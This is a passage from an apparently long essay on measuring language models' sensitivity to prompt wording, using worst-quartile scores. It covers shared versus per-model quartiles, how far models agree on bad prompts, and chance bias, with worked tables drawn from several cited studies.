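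The worst-quartile score can add information beyond the overall average only when the tester first averages over many items under each variant. Those per-variant averages can fall between 0 and 1, and how they differ depends on how the failures are distributed across variants.

### Where failures gather

Karmakar and Chatterjee's experiment, which moved the instruction away from the text, is a strong example of failures concentrated in one prompt variant. Scores on short-text classification fell by 6 to 47 points across all ten combinations of five models and two benchmarks, AG News and SST-2. The researchers resampled the 500 items to calculate 95% intervals for the losses, and all ten intervals lay above zero. Even the smallest loss, 6.1 points for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini on SST-2, had an interval of 3.4 to 8.8 points.

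SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. With four variants, the worst quarter is a single variant, and for all five models it is the one with the instruction moved. The means below follow from the accuracies that Karmakar and Chatterjee report, and the last column is 4M − 3:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Worst-quartile score | Lowest the mean allows |
|---|---|---|---|
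| Phi-4-mini | 90.6 | 86.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.1 | 83.2 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 81.4 | 48.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.7 | 62.0 | 14.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.2 | 43.4 | 8.6 |

Google's Gemma-3-4B has a mean almost 3 points higher than Llama-3.2-3B's, but its worst-quartile score is 13 points lower. Gemma and Mistral have means of 81% and 77%, but under their worst variant they do no better than guessing, which would give about 50% on this benchmark.

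The effect depends on the task, so a worst-quartile score from one benchmark is a poor guide to the score on another. On MNLI, which asks about the relation between two sentences, only two of the five models showed a clear loss from moving the instruction. Mistral-7B had a spread of 50 points on SST-2 but only 1.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so its worst-quartile score on MMLU-Pro is at most about 1 point below its mean.

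A reader also could not guess a model's lowest scores from its size. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the spread in scores across prompt variants for ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between spread and size ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 over five benchmarks, and none of the correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. On SST-2, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a spread of 8.4 points, while Mistral-7B, which is almost twice as large, had a spread of 50. With only ten models, a moderate relationship could still have gone undetected.

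Karmakar and Chatterjee's most extreme example concerns confidence, not accuracy. After each answer, they asked the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and a program looked for that number in the reply. On SST-2, the program found one in 94% to 99% of Mistral-7B's replies under three variants, but in only 0.2% under the fourth, a plain paraphrase of the instruction. The mean is 71.8% and the worst-quartile score is 0.2%. They warn that a single pooled figure for this model would look moderate, at 60% to 70%. The 0.2% also depended on the wording of the follow-up question, since asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the share of readable replies under that paraphrase to 32.4%.

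The models in *Brittlebench* are larger, and the set of variants is wider. Romanou and colleagues tested the original prompt and 15 altered forms of it on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Six forms alter words or the spaces around them, for example with typing errors or by deleting short words such as "of". Three add text, such as a persona, three put extra characters at both ends of the prompt, and three are paraphrases. Sixteen variants divide evenly by four, so the published accuracies, averaged over the six benchmarks and without solved examples in the prompt, are enough to calculate a worst-quartile score for each model:

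| Model | Original prompt | Mean accuracy | Worst-quartile score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 79.7 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 74.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 76.2 | 70.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 73.5 | 68.9 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 61.8 | 56.7 | 54.2 |
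| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 39.0 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

Newer versions have since replaced the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain why it scores below much smaller models.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy is between 76.9% and 78.5% under 13 of the 16 prompt variants. It falls to 72.6% when short words are missing, to 70.0% with typing errors and to 62.0% with five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. The mean of 76.2% is below all 13 of the higher results and well above the other three, so it doesn't match the model's accuracy under any variant. Qwen3-8B is 1 point behind Claude Opus 4.5 on the mean and 4 points behind on the worst-quartile score.

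For most of the other models, the worst-quartile score is only 3 to 5 points below the mean. Ranking the eight models by worst-quartile score gives the same order as ranking them by mean. The variants differ in severity. With the default settings, each word had a 50% chance of getting typing errors, far more than most people make. The three paraphrases, which are closer to what another user might write, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point and GPT-5's by about 5. The table also averages over the benchmarks before taking the worst quartile, which tends to raise the worst-quartile score.

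### Rankings and question difficulty

Any single variant can still reorder the models. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each alteration, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. Many of those changes were small. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. The mildest alteration, adding extra spaces around punctuation, gave an average correlation of 0.91. Adding line breaks gave an average of 0.63, slightly more disruption than one model falling three places.

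An earlier study, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), tested models on five cognitive tasks with 30 prompt variations and counted only larger reversals. It compared two small models from 2024, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. When one led by at least 10 points under one variation, the other led by at least 10 points under a different variation 16% of the time.

Low scores that look like prompt failures can have another cause. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 situations in which one person's data also reveals something about others, such as sharing a group photo. The models answered nine questions about each situation, and each question was phrased five ways. Llama-3.1-70B had a mean accuracy of 81.0% and a minimum of 65.1%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B had a mean of 49.7% and a minimum of 3.7%.

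Hussain and colleagues describe the minimum as the worst combination of a question and a phrasing. But Qwen2.5-1.5B's minimum, 3.7%, is also its average over all five phrasings of one question, whether several people co-own the data. Qwen2.5-7B's minimum, 47.6%, is its average over the five phrasings of another question. A minimum can equal an average only if all five phrasings gave the same accuracy, or if the minimum was taken from the question averages. Either way, these two low figures reflect hard questions rather than bad phrasings. To measure the effect of wording, a tester has to average each variant's scores over the same questions and then look for the lowest averages.

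### Stable totals over changing answers

Averaging over items can hide as much as averaging over variants. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before each question without changing the question itself. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. The repeated answers gave each question an accuracy between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem of relying on a single answer.

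Total accuracy usually changed little. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues then took the tenth of the questions on which each model had lost the most. After they subtracted an estimate of the loss that picking the worst tenth would produce by chance, GPT-5.4 had lost 26.2 points on those questions and Mistral Large 3 had lost 53.2. A loss of 26 points on a tenth of the questions lowers the total by only 2.6 points, and gains on other questions can cancel it.

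The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a tester could not have found a common set of fragile questions to remove.

These losses are not worst-quartile scores over prompt variants, because the extra text is not a rewording and the tail consists of questions rather than variants. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern with paraphrases in 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. They generated the paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini and discarded any that failed automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning as the original. Total accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but for up to 23% of the questions, the most common answer across all phrasings was right when the original answer was wrong, or vice versa.

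The mean over paraphrases was informative here too, because it showed a drop in accuracy that a benchmark using only the original wording would have missed. On GSM8K, the mean was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than the accuracy on the original wording for all 13 models. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 94.0% on the original questions and averaged 89.7% over all the wordings.

A worst-quartile score over variants would not show changes that cancel within a variant, where a new wording corrects some answers but makes as many others wrong. Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording, which falls when different wordings cause errors on different questions. This share is suitable when each question must have a dependable answer, and the worst-quartile score when one template handles many questions.

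### When the average is enough

The mean is the right summary when people use the wordings in the same proportions as the test and every error costs the same. If $w_i$ is the share of requests that arrive in wording i, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i S_i$$

which equals the mean accuracy when all the shares are 1/K. A shop that pays the same refund for every wrong answer from its chatbot, and whose customers use all eight wordings equally, would pay the same total with model B as with model D. If B's two bad variants each made up only 1% of the requests and the other six made up the rest, its expected accuracy would be 89.2%. The ordinary mean of 80% would then be too pessimistic, and the worst-quartile score of 50% much more so.

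A buyer who looks only at the worst-quartile score can also choose badly. Suppose one model scores 70% under all eight variants, and another scores 100% under six and 60% under two. Their worst-quartile scores are 70% and 60%, which favors the first model. But the second is 30 points better under six variants and only 10 points worse under the other two. The first model would be preferable only if scoring below 70% did serious harm, for example by making the product unusable.

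In some tests, changing the prompt has little effect. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) asked six commercial models to choose between money sooner and more money later, and calculated the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The test was repeated with 36 prompt variants. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the results, and the prompt variant explained 0.31%, which was not statistically significant.

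This is good evidence that those variants were harmless on average, but the change was mild, since the 36 prompts differed only in a person's name. The score was also an interest rate, for which low does not mean bad. The 0.31% measures only effects that the six models share. If a name had changed the result for one model alone, most of that effect would have fallen into the remaining 1.8% of the variance, together with random noise. And because the models differed so much, even a noticeable prompt effect would have been a small share of the total variance.

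*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports small effects from fuller rewording. Five language models each rewrote the prompts for four tests of the values that models express. In three tests that asked for decisions or had the model select or adopt a value, the standard deviation across the five versions was 1.7% to 2.5% of the mean. In the fourth, a questionnaire in which models describe their own values, it was 9.3%. For scores where lower is worse, such as accuracy, the √3 limit means the worst-quartile score would be at most 4.3% below the mean with a standard deviation of 2.5%, and at most 16% below with one of 9.3%. When the standard deviation is around 2.5%, a tester can reasonably report only the mean and standard deviation.

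Letting a model reason before it answers can also reduce the losses that an average hides, though by very different amounts. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Romanou and colleagues tried the same with Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typing errors, missing short words or extra spaces, and the average drop in accuracy shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

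## One quartile for all models or one for each

When a test covers several models, the tester can score each model on its own worst quartile or score them all on one shared quartile. To find the shared quartile, the tester averages each variant's accuracy over all the models and takes the quarter of the variants with the lowest averages. Each model's own quartile is the better basis for comparing models, because the score depends only on that model's answers. The shared quartile is more useful for finding prompts that cause trouble for several models at once, but it depends on which models are in the study and tends to become milder as more are added.

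### Removing a model

Here are the four invented models again, with the average accuracy under each variant:

| Model | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 | V7 | V8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| D | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Average of all four | 73.5 | 78.5 | 86 | 86 | 84 | 84 | 76.5 | 71.5 |
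| Average without C | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 82 | 82 | 72 | 65.3 |

V8 and V1 have the lowest averages over all four models, so they form the shared quartile. B scores 90 and 40 under them, so its shared-quartile score is 65. C also gets 65, and A and D each get 80.

If the tester drops C from the study, V1 is no longer a bad variant, because C was the only model that did poorly under it. V7 takes its place. B's score falls from 65 to 50 and D's from 80 to 76, although neither model has changed a single answer. Other line-ups give other results:

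| Models in the study | Shared quartile | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | V1, V8 | 80 | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| A, B, D | V7, V8 | 80 | 50 | – | 76 |
| A, C, D | V1, V2 | 80 | – | 50 | 84 |
| A, C, D and two copies of B | V7, V8 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 76 |
| Own quartiles, any line-up | – | 80 | 50 | 50 | 76 |

A and D tie in the full study, but A is ahead if C is missing and D is ahead if B is missing. A reader who only wants to choose between A and D would get a different answer depending on a third model they may not care about.

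D's 84 in the third row is higher than its mean accuracy of 80. An own-quartile score can't exceed the model's mean, but a shared-quartile score can, because the model may do well on variants that are bad for the others. A model's shared-quartile score is never below its own-quartile score, since the latter is the average over its worst variants. Averaged over the four models, the shared-quartile score is 72.5 and the own-quartile score is 64.

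The row with two copies of B resembles a study that includes two releases from the same model family. Together the copies outweigh C, so the shared quartile consists of B's two bad variants. C therefore comes first with 90, although it has two bad variants of its own.

Even with a fixed set of models, the shared quartile depends on how the tester combines their results. Averaging accuracies gives more influence to models whose accuracy varies widely. A has no influence because its accuracy is the same on every variant. To weight the models more equally, the tester can rank the variants within each model and average the ranks. In the four-model study, this selects V7 and V8 instead of V1 and V8, because D's 8-point drop then counts about as much as C's larger drops. This change raises C's score from 65 to 90.

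### More models, a milder quartile

We can work out the effect of the number of models under simple assumptions. A model's accuracy under a variant is its mean accuracy plus a variant effect, which is negative for a bad variant. We assume that there are many variants, that their effects are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation σ for every model, and that the effects for any two models have correlation ρ. If ρ = 1, each variant has the same effect on every model, while if ρ = 0, a variant's effect on one model does not help predict its effect on another.

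The tester averages the effects over M models before picking the quartile. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\Big(M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

The lowest quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. (The density at the 25% point is 0.318, and dividing it by 0.25 gives 1.27.) The shared-quartile score therefore lies, on average, this far below the mean accuracy:

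$$1.27\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

| Number of models M | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27σ | 1.27σ |
| 4 | 0.64σ | 0.84σ |
| 16 | 0.32σ | 0.69σ |
| Limit for very large M | 0 | 0.64σ |

With one model, the shared and own quartiles are the same. As the tester adds models, the own-quartile score stays 1.27σ below the mean, while the shared-quartile score rises towards the mean. If σ is 4 points and ρ is 0.25, the shared-quartile score is 5.1 points below the mean with one model, 3.4 points with four and 2.8 points with 16. A reader who compared a study of four models with a study of 16 could mistake the smaller gap for an improvement in the models.

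Averaging over many models cancels out the effects specific to each model and leaves only the part they share. That part has a standard deviation of σ√ρ, so the limit is 1.27σ√ρ. If ρ is 0, there is no shared part, so the variants with the lowest averages are close to a random quarter for any one model, and the shared-quartile score approaches the mean.

The factor of 1.27 is slightly too large for small sets of variants. For a normal distribution, the expected value is 1.20 with 16 variants and 1.14 with eight. Assuming equal σ for all models is a bigger simplification. If a few models vary much more than the rest, they largely determine which variants are in the shared quartile, and their scores on it fall further below their own averages than the other models' scores do.

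### Measuring agreement between models

Whether a shared quartile is worth reporting depends on how far the models have the same bad variants. One obvious measure is the share of a model's own quartile that also lies in the own quartile of every other model. By chance, a given variant is in each of the other M − 1 quartiles with probability 1/4, so the expected share is

$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{M-1}$$

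This is 25% for two models, 1.6% for four, 0.02% for seven and about one in a billion for 16. We therefore learn very little from finding no variant common to all 16 quartiles, because a variant is excluded if it is missing from just one of them.

The average overlap between pairs of models is a better measure because its chance level stays at 25% for any number of models. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a correlation of 0.25 would give an average pairwise overlap of about 36%. A tester can subtract 0.25 from the overlap and divide by 0.75 to get a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical quartiles.

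Pairwise overlap is coarse when there are few variants. With eight variants, each quartile has two members, and the worst quartiles of two unrelated models share no variant 54% of the time. Pairwise overlap also requires a rule for ties, because A has no distinct worst quartile and D has four variants tied for two places.

A measure of rank agreement uses all the variants instead of only the lowest quarter. The simplest is the rank correlation between two models' variant accuracies, averaged over all pairs of models. A common alternative is Kendall's W, or coefficient of concordance, which adds up each variant's ranks over the models and compares the variation in these sums with the largest variation possible. It is 1 when all models rank the variants identically. Its chance level isn't 0, however, but 1/M, so values from groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable. If there are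 no ties, it converts exactly into the average rank correlation between pairs:

$$\bar r = \frac{M\,W_{\text{Kendall}} - 1}{M - 1}$$

### An early test with paraphrased requests

The best-known evidence on agreement comes from 2024. Cao and colleagues ran their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, with its eleven wordings of each request, on seven models of the time. The scores are a model's estimated chances, in percent, of beating GPT-4 Turbo, with the worst and best wordings taken request by request:

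| Model | Average | Worst wording | Best wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 32.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 | 34.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 47.2 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 53.7 |

The larger Llama and Gemma models had higher averages than the smallest ones, but also wider gaps. The gap also depends on the number of wordings. For Llama-2-70B, the worst score averaged 14.0% over all sets of five wordings, 9.9% over sets of ten and 9.4% with all eleven. Cao and colleagues chose ten paraphrases because the scores had begun to level off.

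They then checked whether the worst wording of a request was the same for different models. It was the same for the three Llama models in 2% of requests, for the two Gemma models in 13%, and for all seven models almost never. They concluded that the worst wordings are mostly specific to a model, but overlap more within a family.

The first conclusion stands, but the second needs correcting for the number of models in each group. With eleven wordings, three unrelated models would have the same worst wording in 0.8% of requests and two unrelated models in 9%, so the 13% for Gemma is only a little above chance. For the two worst wordings, Cao and colleagues report an overlap of less than 20% for Gemma, and chance alone would give 18%.

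Kendall's W needs the same correction. The last column here converts the published values into average rank correlations:

| Group | Models | Kendall's W | Chance level | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral at 7B | 3 | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| All models | 7 | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

In the raw values, agreement within the Gemma family looks more than twice as strong as among all seven models. After conversion, the two are about the same, and only the Llama family is slightly above the rest. Cao and colleagues also classed any W above 0.5 as strong agreement, which covered 64% of requests for the Gemma pair. But for two models, W exceeds 0.5 whenever their rankings are positively correlated, however weakly, and this happens about half the time by chance.

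A correlation near 0.1 is low, but it may understate how much models share bad templates. Each ranking covers the wordings of a single request, so luck in a few answers can reorder it. Ranking templates by their accuracy over hundreds of items averages out much of that luck, and the differences that remain depend on the task. In Sadrieh's experiments, a few templates did poorly on all items of HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the worst template depended mostly on the item.

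Cao and colleagues also tried to predict bad wordings without scoring the answers, but found no dependable way to do so, at least for the models they tested. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, had little or no correlation with score for about 45% of requests, and the rest were split almost evenly between positive and negative correlations. A small network trained on Llama-2-7B's internal states picked the better of two wordings about half the time. When asked which of two wordings would give the better answer, the Llama models and ChatGPT were right in only 50% to 53% of cases, and in at most 59% when the choice was between the best and the worst.

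### Agreement in later tests

In a clinical test, by contrast, all five models had their lowest accuracy on the same template. Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025), in *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, turned the World Health Organization's guidelines on childhood illness into 432 multiple-choice questions of five kinds, with four templates for each kind. In a 2026 revision they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, o4-mini and two smaller open models. On the worst template, which asked when a child with a given condition should return for follow-up, accuracy was between 14% and 57%.

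This is weaker evidence for a universally bad wording than it appears. The test had only 29 follow-up questions for four templates, or about seven each, so a single answer can move a template's accuracy by 14 points. If each template had its own questions, as those numbers suggest, the seven under this template may have been harder. The templates for the other four kinds of question ask about other subjects, such as symptoms or treatments, so comparing this template with them mixes the effects of wording and subject.

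Karmakar and Chatterjee avoid these problems by testing the same 500 items under every variant. On SST-2, all five models scored worst on the variant with the instruction moved, so the shared worst quartile is the same as each model's own.

Milder changes have produced much less agreement. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether an element belongs to a short list, for example whether "apple" is in a list of four fruits. They combined 3,024 such questions with 2,880 templates. The models were right between 94.7% and 99.9% of the time, but they made their mistakes in different places. In one class of 480 plainly worded templates, none led all seven models to answer every question correctly, and the most common result was a perfect score on exactly one model. This test is strict because one wrong answer out of 3,024 disqualifies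 a template.

Some models did much better when the list came first and others when the element came first, which is a more direct sign of disagreement. Averaging over the models would cancel these opposite effects, and a shared quartile could miss both. Hergert and colleagues also measured how often two models were wrong on the same prompt. This tendency was fairly weak for most pairs but much stronger for Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, two releases of the same size from the same developer. Such a pair would act much like the two copies of B.

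The clearest reversal is in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025). Six models graded 2,780 journal articles for research quality under 58 similar prompts, and each prompt was judged by how well the resulting grades correlated with a researcher's own. Prompts that mentioned that the grade was "based on the title and abstract" were among the worst for Google's Gemma3-27B and among the best for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Across all 58 prompts, these two models' results correlated at −0.68. The correlations for the other pairs ranged from −0.23 to 0.52, and the average over all 15 pairs was 0.14.

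That average can serve as a rough value of ρ. With six models and ρ = 0.14, the formula puts the shared quartile 0.68σ below the mean, about half as far as each model's own quartile. With the seven models and correlation of 0.11 from Cao and colleagues, the distance is 0.62σ. These figures are only rough estimates, because neither study measured accuracy over a fixed set of questions with single correct answers, and some of the 58 prompts changed the task by allowing fractional grades.

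In the grading study, σ also differed widely between models. Llama 4 Scout's correlation with the researcher's grades ranged from 0.03 to 0.40 across prompts, while DeepSeek R1's stayed between 0.19 and 0.26. A shared worst quartile, chosen by the prompts' average scores across models, would reflect the prompts that lowered Llama 4 Scout's scores far more than those that lowered DeepSeek R1's.

Experiments on whether good prompts transfer between models have had similarly mixed results. *The language of prompting* (2023) reported many cases in which the best prompt for one model and dataset lost more than 20 points on another model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt selected for the model Jev 1.13 improved the chess-puzzle results of all seven other models. The prompt selected for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave the largest gain on its own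 model but worsened the results of five of the seven others. These failures are further evidence that wording affects models differently, though they don't prove that bad prompts also fail to transfer.

Whether models agree on the worst prompts may depend on what the variant does. A prompt that makes the question harder to recognize, for example by separating it from its instruction, can lower every model's score. Among prompts that are all clear to a human reader, the worst one differs more from model to model.

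### The worst quarter of models

With four models, the worst quarter of them is a single model. In the invented study, that model is C under V1 and V2, A under V3 and V4, D under V5 and V6, and B under V7 and V8. All four have the same mean accuracy, so no model is the weakest overall.

This score depends even more on which models are tested than the shared quartile does. Lundin and colleagues report overall accuracies of 68.0%, 67.5%, 66.3%, 56.9% and 49.8%. With fractional weighting, the worst quarter of these five models scores 51.2%. Without the weakest model, MedGemma-4B, the score would have been 56.9%. The worst quarter of models is useful only if the study covers a defined population, such as every model that a hospital is considering.

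### Comparing models and finding bad prompts

Using each model's own worst quartile of variants makes models easier to compare, because a model's score doesn't change when other models are added or removed. Two laboratories that use the same variants and items can therefore put their results in one table even if they tested different models.

When each model has its own worst quartile, B's score comes from V7 and V8 and C's from V1 and V2. One objection is that this compares the models on different prompts, but both models faced all eight variants, and the tester applied the same rule to each. The objection is stronger when someone must use one prompt for several models, as a company does when it switches suppliers without rewriting its template. The company needs to know each model's accuracy with that template, or with each candidate template if it hasn't chosen one yet. A shared quartile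 is only a rough substitute, because it averages over prompts the company may never use.

A tester looking for bad prompts wants to know about the variants, not the models, so pooling the models makes sense. The shared quartile identifies variants to rewrite or warn users about, but some of them may be bad for only one model. In the four-model study, V1 is in the shared quartile only because of C, and it is one of D's best variants. Testers should therefore list, next to each variant in the shared quartile, how many models have it in their own worst quartile.

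A stricter check is to choose the quartile using all models except one, then score the model left out. When B is left out, the worst quartile for the other three models is V1 and V2, but these prompts are not bad for B, which scores 90 under them.

A tester who wants to follow the same bad prompts over time can choose a shared quartile once and keep it fixed. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) does something similar with groups of data, measuring the gain from a prompt change on the group that was worst at the start. If the change lifts that group above another, the other becomes the new worst group, and the worst-group score shows only part of the first group's gain. A fixed set of prompt variants likewise keeps the test the same when a model improves or the tester adds a new one.

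The fixed set has a drawback of its own, because it is harsher on the models that helped to select it than on later ones. When the average effect over the M original models falls by one point, a new model's accuracy is expected to fall by only

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/M}$$

points. With four original models and ρ = 0.25, this is 0.57. If σ is 4 points, the original models score 3.4 points below their means on the fixed set and a new model only 1.9 points below. The newcomer gains 1.4 points without being any more robust. With 16 original models the ratio rises to 0.84, and the advantage shrinks to about 0.4 points.

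Prompts selected because models failed them can also become easier as models improve. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 simple questions in groups of four related prompts. They kept a prompt only if at least one model on a panel of five to seven had failed it at least once in four attempts. Of the 18 models they evaluated, 16 came out after the collection was complete, and the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly in single attempts. One failure across the whole panel is a weak test of difficulty, and the related prompts can have different correct answers, so they are not strictly prompt variants. A fixed shared quartile could still become easier in the same way, so a tester who keeps one should occasionally rerun all the variants to check whether the same ones still score worst.

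## How much of a low quartile is chance

A variant's measured accuracy depends partly on chance, because another sample of questions, or a second run on the same questions, would give a slightly different figure. The lowest quarter of the measured accuracies tends to contain those that chance lowered, so the worst-quartile score falls below the mean even when all the variants are equally good. With 20 variants and a few hundred questions, this selection bias is commonly one to three points, as large as many of the gaps that a tester might attribute to wording.

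### Twenty equally good variants

Suppose that a model would answer 80% of an unlimited supply of similar questions correctly under each of 20 variants. The tester measures each variant with N items. Assume also that errors under different variants are independent, as if each variant had its own fresh sample of questions. The standard error of one variant accuracy is then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{N}}$$

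which is 1.8 points with 500 items and 4 points with 100.

Of 20 independent values from a normal distribution, the lowest five lie on average 1.21 standard deviations below its mean, and the lowest lies 1.87 below. With 500 items, the worst-quartile score is therefore about 2.2 points below 80% and the minimum about 3.3 points below. With 100 items, the shortfalls are 4.9 and 7.5 points, so the tester would report a worst-quartile score of about 75% for a model that the wording doesn't affect.

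The bias is smaller when the variants really differ. If the true variant accuracies have a standard deviation of σ, the measured ones have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), and the worst-quartile score is too low by about

$$1.21\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2} - \sigma\right)$$

With σ = 4 points, that is 0.5 points for 500 items and 2.0 points for 100 items. A large real effect needs little correction, but a small gap may be almost entirely noise.

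### The same items for every variant

Most prompt tests use the same items for all variants, which makes the errors dependent and the bias smaller. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, accuracy falls under every variant, so the mean and the worst-quartile score fall together and the gap between them hardly changes. Only errors that differ between variants can push a variant into the lowest quarter.

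Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score, the share of variance within items, roughly indicates how much noise remains. If that share is b, the noise that separates equally good variants is s√b instead of s. With 20 variants and 500 items, the worst-quartile bias falls from 2.2 to 1.5 points if the share is one half, which is typical of the open-weight models they tested, and to 1.1 points if it is one quarter.

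The chance selection of questions still shifts all the scores in the table up or down, so both the mean and the worst-quartile score are uncertain estimates for other questions. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions tested from accuracy on a wider set of questions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the tester only wants to describe these exact questions, there is no sampling error.

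Even when all variants are tested on the same items, the order of the variants can change with the choice of items. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts for three small, older models on random subsets of 50, 100 and 200 items, using the same items for every prompt. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, the average rank correlation between two subsets was 0.28 with 50 items and 0.60 with 200. The three best prompts from one subset overlapped with the three best from another by 17% with 50 items and 40% with 200, compared with 15% expected by chance.

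These overlaps are for the best prompts, and Du and colleagues give no such figures for the worst. They do report that clearly poor prompts were easy to identify consistently, and that most of the reshuffling was among prompts with similar accuracy. By the same reasoning, a worst quartile is stable when a few variants score far below the rest, but unstable when many scores are close to its cutoff.

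### More variants or more items

The next table gives the expected shortfall, in points, for equally good variants with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors. The number of variants is always a multiple of four, so the quartile size needs no rounding.

| Variants | Worst-quartile score, 100 items | Worst-quartile score, 500 items | Minimum, 100 items | Minimum, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
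| 4 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 4.5 |

The minimum keeps falling as the tester adds variants, while the worst-quartile score soon settles at 1.27 standard errors below the mean. If one laboratory tests 8 variants and another tests 100, both on 500 items, chance alone makes their minimums differ by about 2 points but their worst-quartile scores by less than 0.3 points. In real data, chance doesn't explain all of the minimum's fall, because a larger set of variants is also more likely to include a truly bad prompt. Minimums from studies with different numbers of variants aren't comparable.

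Worst-quartile scores have the same problem when the number of items differs. With 20 variants, the score from 100 items will be about 2.7 points lower than the score from 500, and adding variants won't remove the difference. Halving the bias takes four times as many items. A tester who can collect only 2,000 answers will get a bias of 1.8 points with four variants of 500 items each, compared with 4.9 points with 20 variants of 100 items each.

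Small samples can also produce large differences in a tail that disappear in larger samples. Zhou estimated an index of how heavy the upper tail of toxicity scores was, before and after adding random noise to a model's numerical representation of the prompts. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to raise the index by 0.28, almost three times the smallest effect Zhou had decided to take seriously. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The fit to the small sample had passed a standard statistical check. Zhou recommends using the smallest effect worth reporting to calculate the necessary sample size before the test, and this advice is equally sound for a worst-quartile score.

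### Chance in the worst groups of data

In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Andrey Marchenko and Oleg Somov measured what happens when researchers report the lowest of several noisy scores. They kept the prompt fixed and calculated accuracy separately for groups of data, such as comments in different languages. The same arithmetic applies to picking the lowest score among prompt variants, but the percentages may differ.

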